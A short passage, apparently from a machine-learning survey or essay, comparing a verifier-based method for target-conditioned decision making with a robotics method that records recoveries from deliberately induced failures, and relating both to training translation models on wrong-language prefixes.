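*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) keeps the return token and adds a verifier that selects among possible actions. After the researchers removed the best recordings from the data, the verifier still brought achieved returns closer to the requested ones. The verifier's role is similar to that of the language identifier in beam search.

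*RePO-VLA* (2026) instead supplies the missing examples. The researchers deliberately move objects out of place or make a robot's grip slip, then record corrections from those states. A robot's ordinary attempts include fewer severe failures, so they provide fewer examples of such recoveries. A comparison with Amin and colleagues' training method did not establish that either method is better overall.

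The equivalent for translation, training on correct continuations of wrong-language prefixes, would be much cheaper, because a program can insert the wrong words automatically.
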